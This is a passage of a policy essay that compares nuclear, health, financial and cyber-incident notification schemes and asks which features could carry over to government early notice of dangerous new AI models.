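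Five months later, governments adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986). It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another country. The country responsible must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that may be affected "forthwith". The IAEA must then inform its members and the other parties forthwith.

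A duty to notify "forthwith" is stricter than a deadline in hours in one way, because a government cannot wait until the last hour and claim to have complied. It is also harder to enforce, because governments can disagree about what "forthwith" means. The treaty has no fines. A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but countries may opt out of both, and negotiations can take a year before either begins.

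The treaty's practical parts are better. Each country names a contact who is available at all times, and the IAEA keeps the list up to date. After the first notice, the notifying country sends details of the release, weather forecasts, its protective measures and the expected behaviour of the radioactive cloud, and later updates them.

The treaty also took effect quickly. It needed the consent of only three states, and the United Nations Treaty Series (1986) shows that Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway all consented on 26 September, the day it was adopted. It came into force a month later and now has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

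The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has not stopped countries from keeping quiet. In the autumn of 2017, European countries learned of a release of radioactive ruthenium-106 only because their own monitoring stations detected it. No government reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals in Russia, but Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was responsible. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to threaten health, so the treaty may not have required a notice.

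### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries. According to the World Health Organization's *International Health Regulations*, the latest version took effect on 19 September 2025 and applies to 182 of those countries. The United States rejected the latest amendments.

The World Health Organization (WHO) *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) requires a country to assess unusual outbreaks with a standard set of questions. If an outbreak may be an international emergency, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment and then keep sending laboratory results, case numbers and other details.

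WHO can use news stories and other unofficial reports without waiting for a country to notify it, and can ask the country whether the reports are true. The country must reply within 24 hours and provide whatever information it has. Countries should also tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, about evidence of a risk abroad, such as a sick traveller.

WHO must send other governments, in confidence, the information they need to respond. But it is limited in how widely it can share a country's own notice until the outbreak has spread internationally, become an official emergency or met one of a few other conditions. These limits make governments more willing to report early but can leave their neighbours uninformed. Under the latest amendments, if a country refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO "should", rather than "may", share what it knows with other countries.

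The regulations worked only in part at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of the outbreak through the unofficial route, without a formal notice, when its office in China found a statement about cases of pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, later than the 24 hours the regulations allow. The regulations contain no penalty for a late reply.

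### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Duty to pass the warning on | Penalty | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary US review of AI models | Planned release of a model above the NSA's threshold | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | US government, led by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA | None in the order | None in the order | Results not public |
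| Dodd-Frank Act, section 806(e) | A change that could materially affect risk | 60 days before the change, plus 60 if it is novel or complex | The clearing house's or payment system's supervisor | Full copy to the Fed | Fines and orders, as for a bank | The SEC trusted one clearing house's analysis too readily |
| Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | Discovery of a flaw | By custom, often 45 or 90 days before publication | The software's maker | None | None, but the finder can publish | Suspected leak of Microsoft's notices in 2025 |
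| US bank incident rule | Serious disruption, actual or likely, after harm to a system | 36 hours after the bank's decision | Main federal regulator | None | None in the rule; general powers over banks | Reports confidential |
| DORA | Major computer incident | 4 hours after classification and normally within 24 hours of awareness; then 72 hours; then a month | National supervisor | To EU authorities, the ECB for banks, and other countries where relevant | Set by member states | 3,383 incidents in 2025, unevenly reported |
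| 1986 nuclear convention | Accident with a possible cross-border release | "Forthwith" | Affected countries and the IAEA | The IAEA informs its members and parties | None | Nobody reported the 2017 ruthenium release |
| International Health Regulations | Possible international health emergency | 24 hours after assessment | WHO | WHO tells other countries in confidence, with limits | None | China took two days to answer WHO in January 2020 |

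### What an AI scheme could borrow

Section 806(e) requires that the Federal Reserve receive a copy of every notice. If the June executive order had included the same requirement, the Fed would have learned about each model under review at the same time as the lead agencies. The Treasury could start sending the Fed copies without waiting for an amendment.

The clearing-house rule also covers changes to existing operations, while the AI review centres on the release of a new model. An upgrade such as the later version of Mythos Preview can therefore go unreported. A notice rule for AI could cover any change that materially increases what outsiders can do with a model, including better tools, weaker safeguards or a much larger group of users. The authority would have to define "materially", as the financial supervisors had to do for clearing houses. One possible test is whether the change doubles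 the model's success rate on an agreed set of attacks.

A developer should be able to fix a weak safeguard immediately and report the change the next day, as a clearing house can in an emergency. Otherwise the rule would leave customers exposed during the notice period.

DORA's staged reports would suit AI because a developer knows little about a new model at first and learns more by testing it. Larkfield AI, the fictional developer of Heron 3, could send a few lines when the model first took over a simulated network, and a full notice on 1 March. A month after the general release on 12 April, it could send a final report comparing its predictions with what happened. Supervisors would gradually learn from such reports which developers' forecasts to trust.

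The nuclear and health schemes both keep a current list of people who can be reached by telephone at any hour. WHO also has countries confirm their contact details every year. Copying these practices for AI notices would cost almost nothing.

A right to ask questions, like WHO's, would have helped when news of Mythos Preview leaked on 26 March. If the Bank of England had been able to ask Anthropic about the leak on 27 March, with an answer due within 24 hours, it would have had one ten days before the announcement. Anthropic could have confirmed the model existed and named the kinds of software at risk without sharing technical details. Such a right would need a law or a signed agreement, and China's slow answer to WHO in 2020 suggests that a deadline without a penalty may be missed.

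The nuclear treaty also shows that an agreement can begin with very few members. The United States and Britain could agree to warn each other's central banks about dangerous models and let other countries join later. That would be much faster than getting the whole G20 to agree.

### What does not carry over

A clearing house already has a supervisor, which examines it at least once a year and can demand any information it needs to judge a change. The law also lets the supervisor examine outside services that are integral to the clearing house's operations. No financial authority supervises AI developers this way. A financial authority would have to identify the developers, gain the right to question them and hire people who understand the answers before it could judge a notice.

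Financial notification rules overlap slightly with early notice of new AI models. If a clearing house wanted to run a critical operation on a new model, it might have to give 60 days' notice, and its supervisor might be able to examine the developer's service. But this would cover only the clearing house's own use of the model, and would not warn anyone that criminals were about to get the same model.

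The power to object would be the hardest feature to transfer to AI models. Under section 806(e), a change can go ahead if the supervisor does not object within 60 days. That is reasonable when the supervisor understands clearing houses. A bank supervisor who could not evaluate an AI model would either appear to accept it by staying silent or object to everything unfamiliar.

Accidents and outbreaks are visible to people outside the organisation responsible. Detectors in Sweden picked up radiation from Chernobyl, and WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a public website. Customers soon notice when a bank's app stops working. A dangerous AI model is easier to conceal because it can run on a developer's computers for months without any outward sign. Outsiders therefore depend on leaks, employees and independent testers to find out about it.

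Shah writes in the Yale Journal on Regulation that the American bank rule grew out of years of informal reporting of cyber incidents, and that the government's security orders for pipelines followed the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021. Regulators and companies could study the public facts of those incidents. Officials still had to revise the pipeline orders repeatedly over two years because they had written them in a hurry. The warning about Mythos Preview, by contrast, rested on a private briefing, and the banks could not check the facts behind it.

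A notice about a model is also a forecast, which makes penalties difficult. If a bank reports an outage three days late, its own records will show the delay. But suppose a developer's model breaks into a test network in 5% of attempts, so the developer sends no notice. A month after release, users with better tools reach 50%. The developer may have hidden something, or it may have tested honestly and been wrong. A fair law would punish a developer for withholding its results or skipping a required test, but not for a wrong prediction.

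Clearing houses also have to make forecasts, because their notices describe the expected effects of a change. But they are predicting the behaviour of systems they run and members they know, whereas the effect of a new model depends on what strangers do with it and how quickly thousands of banks install patches. Forecasts about new models will improve slowly with experience, because only a few important models appear each year, compared with more than 3,000 incidents reported under DORA.

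Vulnerability disclosure handles this uncertainty better, since a finder can usually demonstrate that a flaw is real. However, it relies on a finder who is separate from the maker and publishes if the maker delays. An AI developer discovers its own model's abilities and profits from releasing it, so there is no outsider to publish if the developer says nothing. An institute such as AISI could do so, but a developer that feared publication might stop giving it models.

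Finally, the schemes differ in how widely warnings should be shared. Telling everyone quickly about a nuclear accident makes sense because publicity does not worsen the radiation, but a notice about unpatched software flaws can help attackers exploit them. An AI scheme could therefore copy the IAEA's duty to inform every member and limit it to the release date and the general nature of the danger.
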